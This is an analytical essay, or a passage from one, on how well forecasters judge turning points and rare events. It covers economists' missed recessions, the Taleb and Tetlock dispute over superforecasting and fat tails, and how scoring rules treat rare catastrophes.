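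But the forecasts show that economists had little idea which countries were in danger. In the spring of the year before a recession, the average forecast was for growth of about 3 percent, very close to the usual forecast for any year. If economists had put the risk at 30 percent in those countries and 12 percent elsewhere, by the same arithmetic their forecasts for those countries would have been about a percentage point lower. In forecasting tournaments, this failure a year ahead would be called poor discrimination. Forecasts for recession years began to fall below the usual level around the middle of the previous year, so economists did notice trouble, but they greatly underestimated it.

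Economists' forecasts of recessions improved over time. In April of the year before each recession, they had forecast none of the 70 recessions before 2008 and five of the 83 from 2008 on. By April of the recession year, they had forecast 25 of the earlier group and 59 of the later one. Much of this improvement may be due to when the recessions happened, because 40 of the 83 later ones were in 2009, and by April of that year Lehman Brothers had been bankrupt for seven months.

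The IMF's forecasts provide no independent check on the private consensus, because across all years the two sets of errors had a correlation above 0.9. The IMF predicted six recessions in the spring of the year before they occurred. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Brigden found that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred. His count included countries as small as Nauru. In the 63 countries that An and colleagues studied, the IMF had projected about half by that point. In both counts, warnings more than a few months ahead were very rare.

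### Why the revisions came late

Economists may lack the information to predict a recession. Data arrive late, models are poor at producing large swings, and some recessions follow political shocks that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Economists may also lack the incentive, if wrongly predicting a recession would hurt their reputation more than correctly predicting one would help it. Or they may be slow to change their minds. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that people take in good and bad news gradually, so their forecasts move in a series of small steps.

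If a forecast already reflects everything known, its next revision should depend only on news and should not be predictable from the last one. To test Nordhaus's idea, An and colleagues compared the revision between October and the following April with the one between April and the next October. When the consensus had fallen by one point over the winter, it fell by a further 0.35 points on average over the summer. For IMF forecasts, the further fall was 0.21 points. Economists could therefore have improved their forecasts by making the first revision larger.

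In recession years, this pattern was too weak to detect, and the paper concludes that the sluggishness disappears in a recession. That reading is generous to forecasters. In the same regression, forecasts for recession years fell by about 1.6 points more over the summer than forecasts for other years, whatever had happened over the winter. Such large late revisions could mean that news arrived late or that forecasters waited until the evidence was overwhelming. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations, because it picks out the recession years with hindsight. Choosing years for their bad outcomes also guarantees that even an ideal forecaster will look too optimistic on average.

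Forecasters also missed booms, years in which a country grew by more than one standard deviation above its own average. In December of the boom year, their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low. Fear of wrongly announcing a recession cannot explain this. An and colleagues take it as some support for the explanation that forecasters lacked information, and also for Nordhaus's view. An incentive to stay close to colleagues' forecasts would fit equally well, since it protects an economist from being wrong alone in both booms and slumps. Excluding recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis changed the results little. An and colleagues say they have not explained the failure.

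### When a correct call counts against the forecaster

Each time the consensus missed a slump, some economists had expected it. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that relying on such forecasters next time can be a mistake, because a correct prediction of an extreme outcome may be evidence of poor judgment.

Denrell and Fang formally model the difference between careful and intuitive forecasters. The two might each get a noisy hint about next year's inflation, such as a conversation with a manufacturer who cannot keep up with orders. The careful forecaster remembers that extreme inflation is rare and that the hint may be misleading, so she moves her forecast only part of the way from the usual rate towards the rate the hint implies. The intuitive forecaster takes the hint at face value. A simple numerical version of the model shows why a successful prediction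 can come from the worse forecaster.

Suppose the outcome follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the hint equals the outcome plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The best single guess is half the hint. The intuitive forecaster uses the whole hint, which doubles the average squared error. If outcomes and forecasts above 2 count as extreme, about 228 outcomes will be extreme over 10,000 forecasts.

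| Over 10,000 forecasts | Careful | Intuitive |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme forecasts | 23 | 786 |
| Extreme forecasts that come true | 14 | 145 |
| Share of extreme forecasts that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Extreme outcomes missed | 214 | 83 |

The careful forecaster's extreme forecasts come true far more often than the intuitive forecaster's, but she hardly ever makes one. If the two kinds are equally common, a correct extreme forecast chosen at random is about ten times more likely to come from an intuitive forecaster. Someone who knows only about that success should therefore lower their opinion of the forecaster's accuracy. Someone who also knows about the failed forecasts can judge accuracy much better, because the share of extreme forecasts that came true distinguishes the two kinds.

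The evidence from real forecasters comes from a *Wall Street Journal* survey that asks economists to predict interest rates, inflation and similar figures. The study used three years of quarterly forecasts, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The researchers counted how often an economist's prediction differed from the average prediction by more than 20 percent when the outcome did too. According to the trading blog Daily Speculations, this measure had a correlation of 0.53 with the economist's average error, so economists with more of these hits tended to be less accurate overall. Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the most accurate economists stayed closest to conventional wisdom.

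One successful forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the two previous periods. Two laboratory experiments had similar results, and Denrell says the participants who made the wildest predictions tended to be nonconformists who liked taking risks.

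Daily Speculations objects that the correlation is partly built into the measure, because people who often stray from the average will have more extreme hits and more large errors. That is true, but it is also the mechanism the authors propose. The blog's more serious complaint is that the forecasts ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and all the economists faced the same few surprises in inflation and interest rates. If those surprises had mostly gone the other way, different people would have had the hits. The survey also can't show that the bold forecasters misread their evidence, since some may have known that a lone correct call brings more publicity than a good average.

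In the survey, the more accurate economists tended to have fewer extreme hits. This fits Taleb's suspicion that a good ordinary record may be a "reverse indicator" for extremes, but the example shows why it isn't enough to confirm it. The careful forecaster misses most extreme outcomes because the study asks her for a single best guess, which is rarely extreme. If the hint is 2, her best guess is 1, but she can also work out that there is an 8 percent chance of an outcome above 2. A client for whom a missed extreme is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should act on any probability above about 5 percent. He would therefore act on the same hint that made the intuitive forecaster sound the alarm, and he would also know how likely the alarm was to be false. Asking for probabilities recovers the warning that a best guess leaves out, provided the forecaster has the width of the tail about right.

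### Three percent on the spread of COVID-19

By 20 February 2020, the World Health Organization had counted about 75,700 confirmed COVID-19 cases, only about 1,100 of them outside China. The superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance that the count would exceed 200,000 a month later, as the blogger Scott Alexander noted that April in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction*. The count on 20 March was about 234,000.

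On the binary question, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.94, close to the worst possible. Investors also seemed to underestimate the risk, since the S&P 500 had closed at a record high the day before the superforecasters made their forecast. A single miss at 3 percent is weak evidence about anyone's calibration.

There is still good reason to think that 3 percent was too low. The worldwide total appeared to be flattening because it combined an epidemic that was levelling off in China with one that was only beginning elsewhere. If China's count settled near 80,000 and cases abroad doubled every five days, the total a month later would have been about 140,000. If they doubled every four days, it would have been about 240,000. A one-day difference in doubling time was therefore enough to decide whether the total crossed the threshold, and nobody could measure growth that precisely in February,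 when few countries were testing widely. A forecast that allowed for the range of plausible growth rates should have put the chance of crossing the threshold above 3 percent.

Covid cases outside China were already growing exponentially, so forecasters could have anticipated the spread without foreseeing a new event, by looking at those cases separately and taking their growth seriously while the numbers were small. Failing to do so is different from missing an outbreak that no one has heard of, and better methods can plausibly fix it. It also shows that a total can change course suddenly because one part of it has been growing steadily all along.

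### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

US officials warned of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine more than two months before it began on 24 February 2022. In early December 2021 they told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and on 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. French intelligence saw much of the same build-up but reached a different conclusion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right. His own services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options.

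The French reasoning was plausible. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then pulled some back, so a forecaster who started from recent experience would have expected another bluff. The invasion did prove hugely costly. The French seem to have judged the costs fairly well but wrongly assumed that Putin judged them the same way.

The Americans, unlike the French, were right that Russia would invade, but they misjudged how the war would go. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, but Russia never captured the city. The Americans would have scored much better than the French on a binary question about an invasion. But a government deciding whether to send weapons also needed to know how the war would go, and the French doubts were useful for judging that.

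These warnings were in words, so they have no Brier scores. Even if they had been scored, warning earlier would have improved the scores only slightly. Suppose a question about an invasion opened 100 days before it happened and was scored daily, as in IARPA's tournament. A forecaster who said 20 percent until the last ten days and 90 percent after that would average 0.577. Another, who rose from 20 to 60 percent 30 days before the invasion and to 90 percent for the last ten days, would average 0.481. The second forecaster gave people 20 more days' notice that war was likelier than not, which they could have used to leave or armies could have used to prepare. Over a season of 100 questions, her earlier warning would improve her overall score by less than 0.001.

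### Officials who expected too much

Judging people who foresaw an invasion also requires counting the invasions they predicted that never happened. The largest body of evidence on such false alarms is *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 of them, mostly at staff colleges. Each participant estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true.

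The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time. When they said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50 percent to everything. They had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

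They also leaned towards believing whatever claim they were asked to judge. Friedman tested this by giving each half of the officials an opposite version of some questions. One half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent at most. Across 280 questions the sums averaged 110 percent, and 244 of them exceeded 100 percent, so the wording of any single question cannot explain the result.

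The survey mostly tested officials' beliefs about present facts. Only 2,546 judgments, about 4 percent, were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Overconfidence and the lean towards "yes" were both stronger in the forecasts, but those questions may also have been harder. The officials also answered without the time or the colleagues they would have had at work. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made as part of their job, and found that the analysts were underconfident.

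Officials may expect too many events and economists too few recessions more because they were asked different kinds of questions than because they differ in temperament. The survey asked officials about specific events, and Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. The economists instead gave a growth rate, and the easiest rate to give is one near the usual figure. If this explanation is right, asking economists directly for the probability of a recession would produce more warnings and more false alarms.

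Besides raising false alarms, the officials underestimated outcomes they thought unlikely. Statements they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome that seems unlikely as closer to 40 percent than to 10. That would have helped on his survey, but it is poor advice for rare events. An economist who followed it would give most countries a 40 percent chance of recession in most years, when the true frequency is 12 percent. How far to move estimates towards 50 percent depends on how often such events happen, and his survey can't be used to work out the right adjustment for wars or crashes.

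A short warning reduced the officials' overconfidence. Those who first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 of those who had not, and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. Such a warning makes people less sure, but it doesn't help them identify which unlikely event is about to happen, which the economists and the French generals had failed to do.

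### How many separate breaks there were

The 153 recessions amount to far fewer than 153 separate tests of forecasters, because many came in clusters. Twenty-seven came in 1998 and 1999, when financial crises were spreading through Asia and other emerging markets. Another 49 came in 2008 and 2009, and 22 in 2012 and 2013, all but one of them in Europe. Almost two thirds of the sample therefore falls into three pairs of years. A forecaster who foresaw the American housing crisis and how banks would spread it could have predicted dozens of recessions from that one insight, and everyone else missed the same dozens. COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine add one episode each.

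These episodes are too few to rank forecasters. Suppose a good forecaster catches 60 percent of turning points and a mediocre one catches 30 percent. Over five independent episodes, the mediocre forecaster will catch at least as many as the good one about a quarter of the time, even before counting false alarms. Having thousands of people answer questions about the same virus or war does very little to increase the number of turning points for comparing them. The evidence that forecasters generally recognize turning points late is much stronger, since this pattern recurs across different crises and in both private and official forecasts.

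## The exchange between tournament researchers and their critics, 2022 to 2023

There were so few turning points on which to compare forecasters that Taleb and Tetlock had to argue largely from principle, and for several years they did so on Twitter. In April 2019 Tetlock offered to respond if Taleb persuaded a good journal to publish a serious critique. The critique appeared in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), a paper mainly about COVID-19 that dismissed superforecasting as a "masquerade" in one sentence and a footnote. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the paper in January 2022. Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers then wrote a reply, and Taleb answered it in 2023 with three new co-authors.

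### The case against a single number

The paper came out of a dispute with the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had warned in March 2020 that governments were making decisions about the pandemic without reliable data. By June he and two colleagues were arguing that COVID-19 forecasting had failed. Taleb and his co-authors thought that the forecasters and their critics had both made the mistake of treating an accurate single number for the death toll as the goal.

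Their main reason is the tail index, which Cirillo and Taleb had put below 1 in a study of 72 pandemics, each with more than 1,000 deaths. A Pareto distribution with such a low index has no finite average, so the average toll of past pandemics never settles, however many one adds. A real pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite, but it depends so heavily on the largest events that it can hardly be estimated from historical data. With an index between 1 and 2, the average exists but settles very slowly. By the paper's calculation, an average drawn from an 80/20 distribution needs about 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

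The paper also explains where such tails come from. Deaths in an epidemic grow exponentially, so a modest error in the growth rate becomes a huge error in the toll. Suppose the logarithm of the growth factor follows an exponential distribution with an average of 2. The growth rate then has a thin tail, but the toll has a tail index of 0.5. Deaths multiply by less than 4 in half of all epidemics, but by more than 100 in one out of ten and by more than 10,000 in one out of a hundred.

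Taleb and colleagues would estimate the tail index rather than predict the toll, and would act early. They say the index can be estimated fairly quickly from the data. In their view, uncertainty strengthens the case for acting, just as doubt about a pilot's skill is a reason to get off the plane before it takes off. They recommended preventing super-spreader events, quarantining travellers from far away, and using cheap measures such as masks.

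The statistician Andrew Gelman had agreed with Taleb that point forecasts are close to useless, but added that forecasting a whole distribution is really hard. Taleb and his co-authors replied that it is worse than hard, and that a distribution built from threshold probabilities will miss the largest events because they have not happened yet. They wrote that using tournaments to assess tails, instead of extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that estimates tails from the largest observations), "is simply wrong and violates elementary probability theory".

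The case against single-point forecasts is strong, but it does not seem to apply to the tournaments, where superforecasters gave probabilities rather than death tolls. The paper itself says that people can forecast the probability of crossing a threshold even under fat tails, and that the Brier score suits such forecasts.

### What better short-run forecasts are good for

Tetlock and colleagues took "masquerade" as close to an accusation of fraud, and pointed out that IARPA and at least ten peer-reviewed journals would have had to be part of it. They wrote that the tournaments were never meant to estimate tails. They compared dismissing the tournaments for not covering catastrophes to dismissing a way to improve eyesight by 30 percent because people still cannot spot predators miles away.

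They also noted that in *The Black Swan*, Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier study of experts. That study used Brier scores to show that experts were poorly calibrated, so the same scores can also show good calibration. This seems right, though it does not address Taleb's point about exposure.

The tournament researchers claim that small events can give early warning of large ones. A skirmish with few casualties in the South China Sea might precede a war between China and the United States, which they suggest could kill 600 million people. This works only if forecasters are good at predicting the small event and the small event carries information about the large one. The tournaments provide good evidence that forecasters can predict small events, but the reply gives no figures on how much those events indicate about large ones.

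Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the chance of such a war is 0.1 percent a year, skirmishes occur in 20 percent of years, and nine out of ten wars begin in a year with a skirmish. The chance of war is then 0.45 percent in a year with a skirmish and about 0.01 percent in a year without one. A forecaster who has good reason to raise the chance of a skirmish from 20 to 30 percent should raise the chance of war from 0.10 to about 0.14 percent. That increase is worth knowing about, but an actual skirmish, which everyone can see, raises the chance much more, to 0.45 percent.

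Tetlock and colleagues also ask what a prudent president would have done if intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent. He might well have stocked up on masks and ventilators. But nobody has shown that tournament forecasters would have estimated 10 percent, and the superforecasters' 3 percent forecast in February 2020, when the virus was already spreading abroad, is a reason to doubt that they would have.

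### Catching half of the real threats

The reply's central argument draws on signal detection theory, a framework for judging how well someone tells real signals from noise. Its two measures are the hit rate, which is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that do. Anyone can raise the hit rate by sounding the alarm more readily, but the false alarm rate then rises too. A more skilled forecaster has a lower false alarm rate at the same hit rate.

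The theory measures skill by how far apart real threats and harmless cases look to the forecaster, in standard deviations. Tetlock and colleagues put this distance at roughly 1.0 for superforecasters and 0.5 for regular forecasters. If the evidence for each kind of case follows a bell curve, a forecaster who wants to catch half of the real threats has to set the bar at the middle of the upper curve. A harmless case then sets off an alarm if it looks at least 1.0 standard deviation more threatening than average, or 0.5 for regular forecasters. This happens 16 and 31 percent of the time. The reply gives these combinations:

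| Real threats caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this view, the two research programmes complement each other. Tetlock is trying to reduce the false alarms that come with catching threats, while Taleb is concerned with where to set the threshold for raising an alarm, which is a value judgment that policymakers have to make. But the bottom row shows that skill helps less as people become more cautious. Even with the better forecasters, someone who insists on catching 99 percent of threats will have to accept alarms in 90 percent of harmless cases.

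The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, so a false alarm rate of 16 percent does not mean that 84 percent of alarms are real. If 100 out of 1,000 possible threats are real, superforecasters who catch half of the real ones sound 50 correct alarms and 144 false ones, so about 26 percent of their alarms are real. If only 10 are real, they sound 5 correct alarms and 158 false ones.

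| Possible threats that are real | Superforecasters' alarms that are real | Regular forecasters' alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 62% |
| 10% | 26% | 15% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.16% |

Raising the threshold for an alarm helps only a little. At a 1 percent base rate, superforecasters who cut their false alarm rate to 1 percent would catch about 9 percent of real threats, and only one in twelve of their alarms would be real.

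An alarm that is right 3 percent of the time can still be worth acting on. Suppose a precaution costs 2 percent of the damage it would prevent. At a 1 percent base rate, the precaution is worth taking when superforecasters sound the alarm, but not when regular forecasters do. Forecasting skill would therefore keep much of its value for rare events, provided the better forecasters distinguish real threats from harmless cases as well as they do on ordinary questions.

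Nobody knows whether they do. The curves are hypothetical, and the estimates of skill behind them come from questions with base rates between 10 and 90 percent. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. They say that no one knows how rare events must be before the benefit disappears, and that their usual measure of discrimination eventually becomes meaningless as events become rarer, although statisticians have proposed alternatives. In 2019 Tetlock mentioned an IARPA project called FOCUS, which would test forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers could know the tail risks, but the reply includes no results from it.

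Taleb's side later answered that the language of false positives is useful in medicine but not in risk and insurance. They have a point, because the simple version of the theory counts every hit the same, whether the war kills 200 people or a million. Weighting alarms by the damage they prevent would fix this if the average damage were known. But with a tail index below 1, that average depends almost entirely on the maximum damage one assumes.

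### How to tell a serious threat from a frivolous one

Taleb and his co-authors want precautions only against some risks, writing in the 2020 paper that "just as there are frivolous lawsuits there are frivolous risk claims." They reserve precaution for systemic risks from multiplicative processes, in which each harm causes further harm, as when an infected person infects others. Car crashes do not spread this way. For multiplicative risks that threaten survival, they would require evidence that something is harmless, whereas people ordinarily wait for evidence of harm before taking precautions.

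In response to the line about frivolous claims, Tetlock and colleagues argue that separating such claims from serious ones takes a judgment of probability, even if nobody states it. Without that judgment, they say, anyone with a frightening enough story about systemic risk could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. They ask how improbable such a story must be before even an extreme value theorist rejects it.

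The kind of process involved can help identify which risks warrant precautions. In January 2020, people could see without a precise forecast that a contagious virus could multiply, and that alone was a good reason to screen travellers. But this test doesn't help with the collider. An accident that destroyed the planet would clearly be systemic, and people dismiss that scenario because they think it extremely improbable. The two camps also disagree about whether the danger from genetically modified crops is systemic, which is itself uncertain.

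It is hard to decide on a precaution without estimating a probability, though the estimate can often be very rough. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 trillion, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 in 10,000, so it makes no difference whether the chance is 1 or 2 percent. If the precaution is a lockdown that costs $2 trillion, the chance has to be above 20 percent, and a forecaster who can tell 10 percent from 30 is very useful. Taleb and his co-authors describe lockdowns as a consequence of having skipped the cheap measures, which suggests that they are thinking of the first kind of decision and Tetlock of the second.

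They also argue that cost-benefit analysis breaks down when the average loss is infinite or when a single loss means ruin. But if a possible loss counts as infinite, any chance of it justifies unlimited spending. That gives governments no way to rank pandemics, asteroids and particle colliders, and they can't pay for unlimited protection against all of them. Tetlock had made this objection on Twitter in 2020, arguing that society can't protect against every possible threat and so has to set priorities. His side has the stronger argument here, but it doesn't follow that superforecasters are the right people to supply the probabilities, since nobody has tested them on such threats.

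### A small error in probability, a large one in size

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) apologise for not answering most of the reply's points, which they consider covered by earlier papers. They restate the difference between a probability and an expected loss, which Taleb had formalised in 2020. They split the expected loss above a threshold K into K times the probability of exceeding it and the expected excess beyond K. For a Pareto tail, the second term is half as large as the first when the tail index is 3 and ten times as large when it is 1.1. Tetlock's side had already agreed that estimating the toll of a war between China and the United States would require forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, and had not denied any of the paper's points about expected loss.

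Taleb and his co-authors go too far when they conclude that skill at predicting the threshold probability provides "no information" on the expected loss. At any given Pareto index above 1, the expected loss is proportional to that probability. Estimating the loss requires both the probability and the shape of the tail, which the probability leaves out.

The counter-reply also contains a new result, which came out of a reading group's discussion of Tetlock's reply in December 2022. It turns the usual question around. Instead of asking how likely a loss is to exceed a given threshold, it asks which threshold a loss has a given probability p of exceeding. For a Pareto tail the answer is

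K = L × p^(−1/a)

where L is a constant that sets the scale. If someone's estimate of p is half the true value, the threshold comes out too high by a factor of 2^(1/a).

| Tail index | Threshold if p is half the true value | Threshold if p is a tenth of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 times too high | 2.2 times too high |
| 1.16 | 1.8 times too high | 7.3 times too high |
| 0.5 | 4 times too high | 100 times too high |

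An estimate of p can't be off by more than 1, but the threshold grows without limit as p approaches zero. Taleb and colleagues describe the uncertainty about p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They show that the average of the resulting thresholds can be infinite even when the error in p is small.

How often this happens depends on how much evidence supports the probability estimate. If an estimate of 1 percent rests on the equivalent of one event in 100 cases (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99), the average threshold is infinite for any tail index of 1 or lower. If it rests on the equivalent of ten events in 1,000 cases, the average is finite even at a tail index of 0.5, and only about 38 percent higher than the threshold for a probability of exactly 1 percent. The result therefore matters most when the estimate rests on few events, as it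 usually does for great wars and severe pandemics.

In a tournament, however, the question sets the threshold, such as more than a million deaths in a pandemic, and forecasters supply only the probability. A forecaster who says 1 percent when the true chance is 2 percent worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0001, and she understates the probability by a factor of two regardless of the tail index.

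The result applies to people who start from a probability and need to know how large an event to plan for, such as a bank that wants enough capital for all but the worst 1 percent of outcomes. A health ministry that relied on the forecaster's 1 percent would take a million deaths as its one-in-a-hundred case. With a tail index of 0.5, the right figure would be 4 million. This difference matters to anyone who plans from tournament forecasts, even though the forecaster's probability was only slightly wrong.

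The counter-reply also claims that, because pandemics and wars have tail indices below 1, forecasts of tail events in conflicts "are not compatible with probability theory". This does not follow, because the chance that a war kills more than a million people is well defined at any tail index, even when the average toll is infinite. According to the 2020 paper, threshold probabilities become easier to estimate as averages become harder to estimate.

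In the counter-reply, Taleb and his co-authors also ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent would make a difference in practice. It would matter only to someone whose decision changes at a probability between those two figures. Tetlock's example of a president whose estimate moves from 1 to 10 percent would change more decisions, so each side picked an example of a size that suited its argument. Neither offered a case in which officials decided differently because a forecast had improved.

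### Two challenges about track records

In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be as open about the results of his hedging strategies as IARPA had been about its tournament. Taleb is affiliated with Universa Investments, a firm that buys protection against market crashes. The reply cited a 2020 article by Aaron Brown, which disputed Universa's claimed return of 4,144 percent for March 2020. According to a summary of the article by the investor Marcos López de Prado, which Tetlock had shared, Universa had measured its profit against the monthly premium it paid, and the true return was 12.8 percent, compared with an average monthly loss of 0.22 percent.

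In their counter-reply, Taleb and his co-authors say that Brown had a conflict of interest and never asked to see the audited returns, which qualified investors can obtain. They also call it unscientific to judge a mathematical claim by a single track record, which can hide tail risks. They are right about this, and the disputed figures help to show why. If the strategy loses 0.22 percent in a typical month, one month with a gain of 12.8 percent covers nearly five years of such losses. The strategy makes money only if those gains come more often than that, and a decade of results is too short to show whether they do. Even if Taleb's mathematics is correct, his fund could still lose money if the market charges too much for protection.

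The critics then ask, if superforecasters are so good, "why aren't they so rich?" They want to know why the project depends on taxpayers and charitable donations, and why its members do not bet on sports and elections, where outcomes are binary and data plentiful. They are asking for a profit record, although they have just rejected one as evidence. Sports betting would at least avoid the problem of small samples, but to make money from it, a forecaster has to beat prices that already reflect what other bettors know, and by enough to cover the costs. Predicting the fall of a government more accurately than intelligence analysts is a different achievement, and there may be no market where a forecaster can profit from it.

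The private sector also uses the method. Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of the project, sells superforecasters' predictions. Attempts to apply tournament scoring to investing are less advanced. In 2019 Tetlock described his own attempt, "Alpha-Brier", as "very much a work in progress".

### What the 2013 paper had said

Taleb and Tetlock also disagree about what their joint 2013 paper says. According to Tetlock's reply, they had recognised in 2013 that the two approaches complement each other. According to a footnote in the counter-reply, the paper says "the exact opposite", and Taleb refused to take part in IARPA's tournament for that reason.

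The 2013 abstract is closer to Taleb's reading. It says that binaries capture real-world exposures poorly and that using binary bets to hedge them "can be disastrous". It also describes binary forecasts as mathematically tractable and largely immune to Black Swans, which is compatible with a division of labour, but it does not propose one. The reply from Tetlock's side describes the 2013 paper inconsistently. The reply's abstract credits the paper with recognising that the approaches are complementary, while the main text says that the paper tried to integrate them and failed.

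In April 2020 Tetlock wrote on Twitter that he and Taleb had split over whether anyone can set sensible priorities without putting probabilities on tail risks. He added that he had invited Taleb to help IARPA design exercises sensitive to such risks. By his account, their quarrel about hidden probabilities was nearly a decade old when it appeared in the journal.

### After the counter-reply

Neither side seems to have published a further reply. The counter-reply says that warning is not the same as predicting, but does not explain how to choose between warnings without implicitly estimating probabilities. It also does not respond to the invitation in Tetlock's reply for extreme value theorists to join new studies of existential risk, either as forecasters or to set an acceptable level of risk. Tetlock's side did not discuss what a tail index below 1 would mean for its signal detection argument.

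Tetlock had already conceded more in an earlier report, which his side's reply cites. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long run are hard to find.

Work outside this exchange also supports the case against point forecasts. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) examined a large set of experts' numerical forecasts and found that their errors appear to have very fat tails. His simulations show that averages of such forecasts may not converge, which undermines the usual hope that a crowd's errors will cancel out. He cites *The Black Swan* but none of the papers in this exchange, and his finding concerns forecasts of quantities, not the probabilities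 that superforecasters give.

Tetlock has also applied the signal detection argument to real long-range forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders, which he collected in 1988 and 1997. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report that a decision-maker who acted whenever proliferation experts gave a country at least a 30 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within five years would have caught 82 percent of the real cases, with a false alarm rate of 4 percent. Those rates equal a distance of about 2.7 standard deviations on the scale used in the 2022 reply, far better than the 1.0 assumed for superforecasters.

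The 82 percent is based on very little data, however. According to the study that supplied it, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Pakistan was the only country on the lists to become a declared nuclear power within five years of the forecasts, when it tested its weapons in 1998. Eleven proliferation experts took part in 1997, so the figure probably means that nine of them gave Pakistan at least a 30 percent chance.

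Three countries acquired nuclear weapons over the 25 years: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The experts again did better than the generalists, but on average they had also given Iran a 52 percent chance of acquiring them. Tetlock and his co-authors admit that the experts' advantage would have quickly disappeared if Iran had built a bomb and led its neighbours to do the same. Experts did no better than generalists at forecasting changes to national borders.

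The researchers chose topics on which between 5 and 25 percent of cases would change over 25 years, so the events were not especially rare either. That range overlaps with IARPA's. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero. A forecaster who saw a 1 in 30 chance of a new nuclear power and one who saw a 1 in 3,000 chance would both have answered zero.

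## Whether any score can reveal judgment of rare events, 2011 to 2026

Even if those forecasters had been free to answer 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000, their scores could hardly have shown who was right. Suppose a catastrophe has a true chance of 2 percent a year, and Clara forecasts 2 percent every year while David forecasts 0.2 percent. The chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe is 82 percent (0.98¹⁰).

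| Ten years with | Chance | Clara's Brier score | David's Brier score | Clara's log score | David's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 82% | 0.0004 | 0.000004 | −0.020 | −0.002 |
| One catastrophe | 17% | 0.0964 | 0.0996 | −0.41 | −0.62 |

After ten quiet years, David has better scores than Clara on both measures. His Brier score is one hundredth of hers, although her forecast was exactly right.

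The quiet years are only weak evidence for David. He gave them a 98 percent chance and Clara gave them 82 percent, so they favour him by a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give David a 55 percent chance of being right. A single catastrophe would favour Clara by a ratio of 10.

The log score keeps these proportions because the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. David gains 0.018 on Clara in each quiet year and loses 2.3 in a catastrophe, so he needs about 127 quiet years to make up for one catastrophe. Under the Brier score he gains 0.0004 in a quiet year and loses 0.036 in a catastrophe, so 90 quiet years are enough. In a century with one catastrophe, David finishes ahead on the Brier score and behind on the log score. If the number of catastrophes is left to chance, he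 has a 40 percent chance of finishing the century ahead on the Brier score and a 13 percent chance on the log score.

Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), made the same point about a world with a 2 percent annual risk of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. The average wait is 50 years, and until the catastrophe happens, the people who said roughly zero will have the better record. If it comes in the fiftieth year, the forecaster who said 2 percent overtakes them on either score. Sempere also worries that because "predict no change" works well on short-range questions, forecasters may absorb it as an intuition without knowing where it came from.

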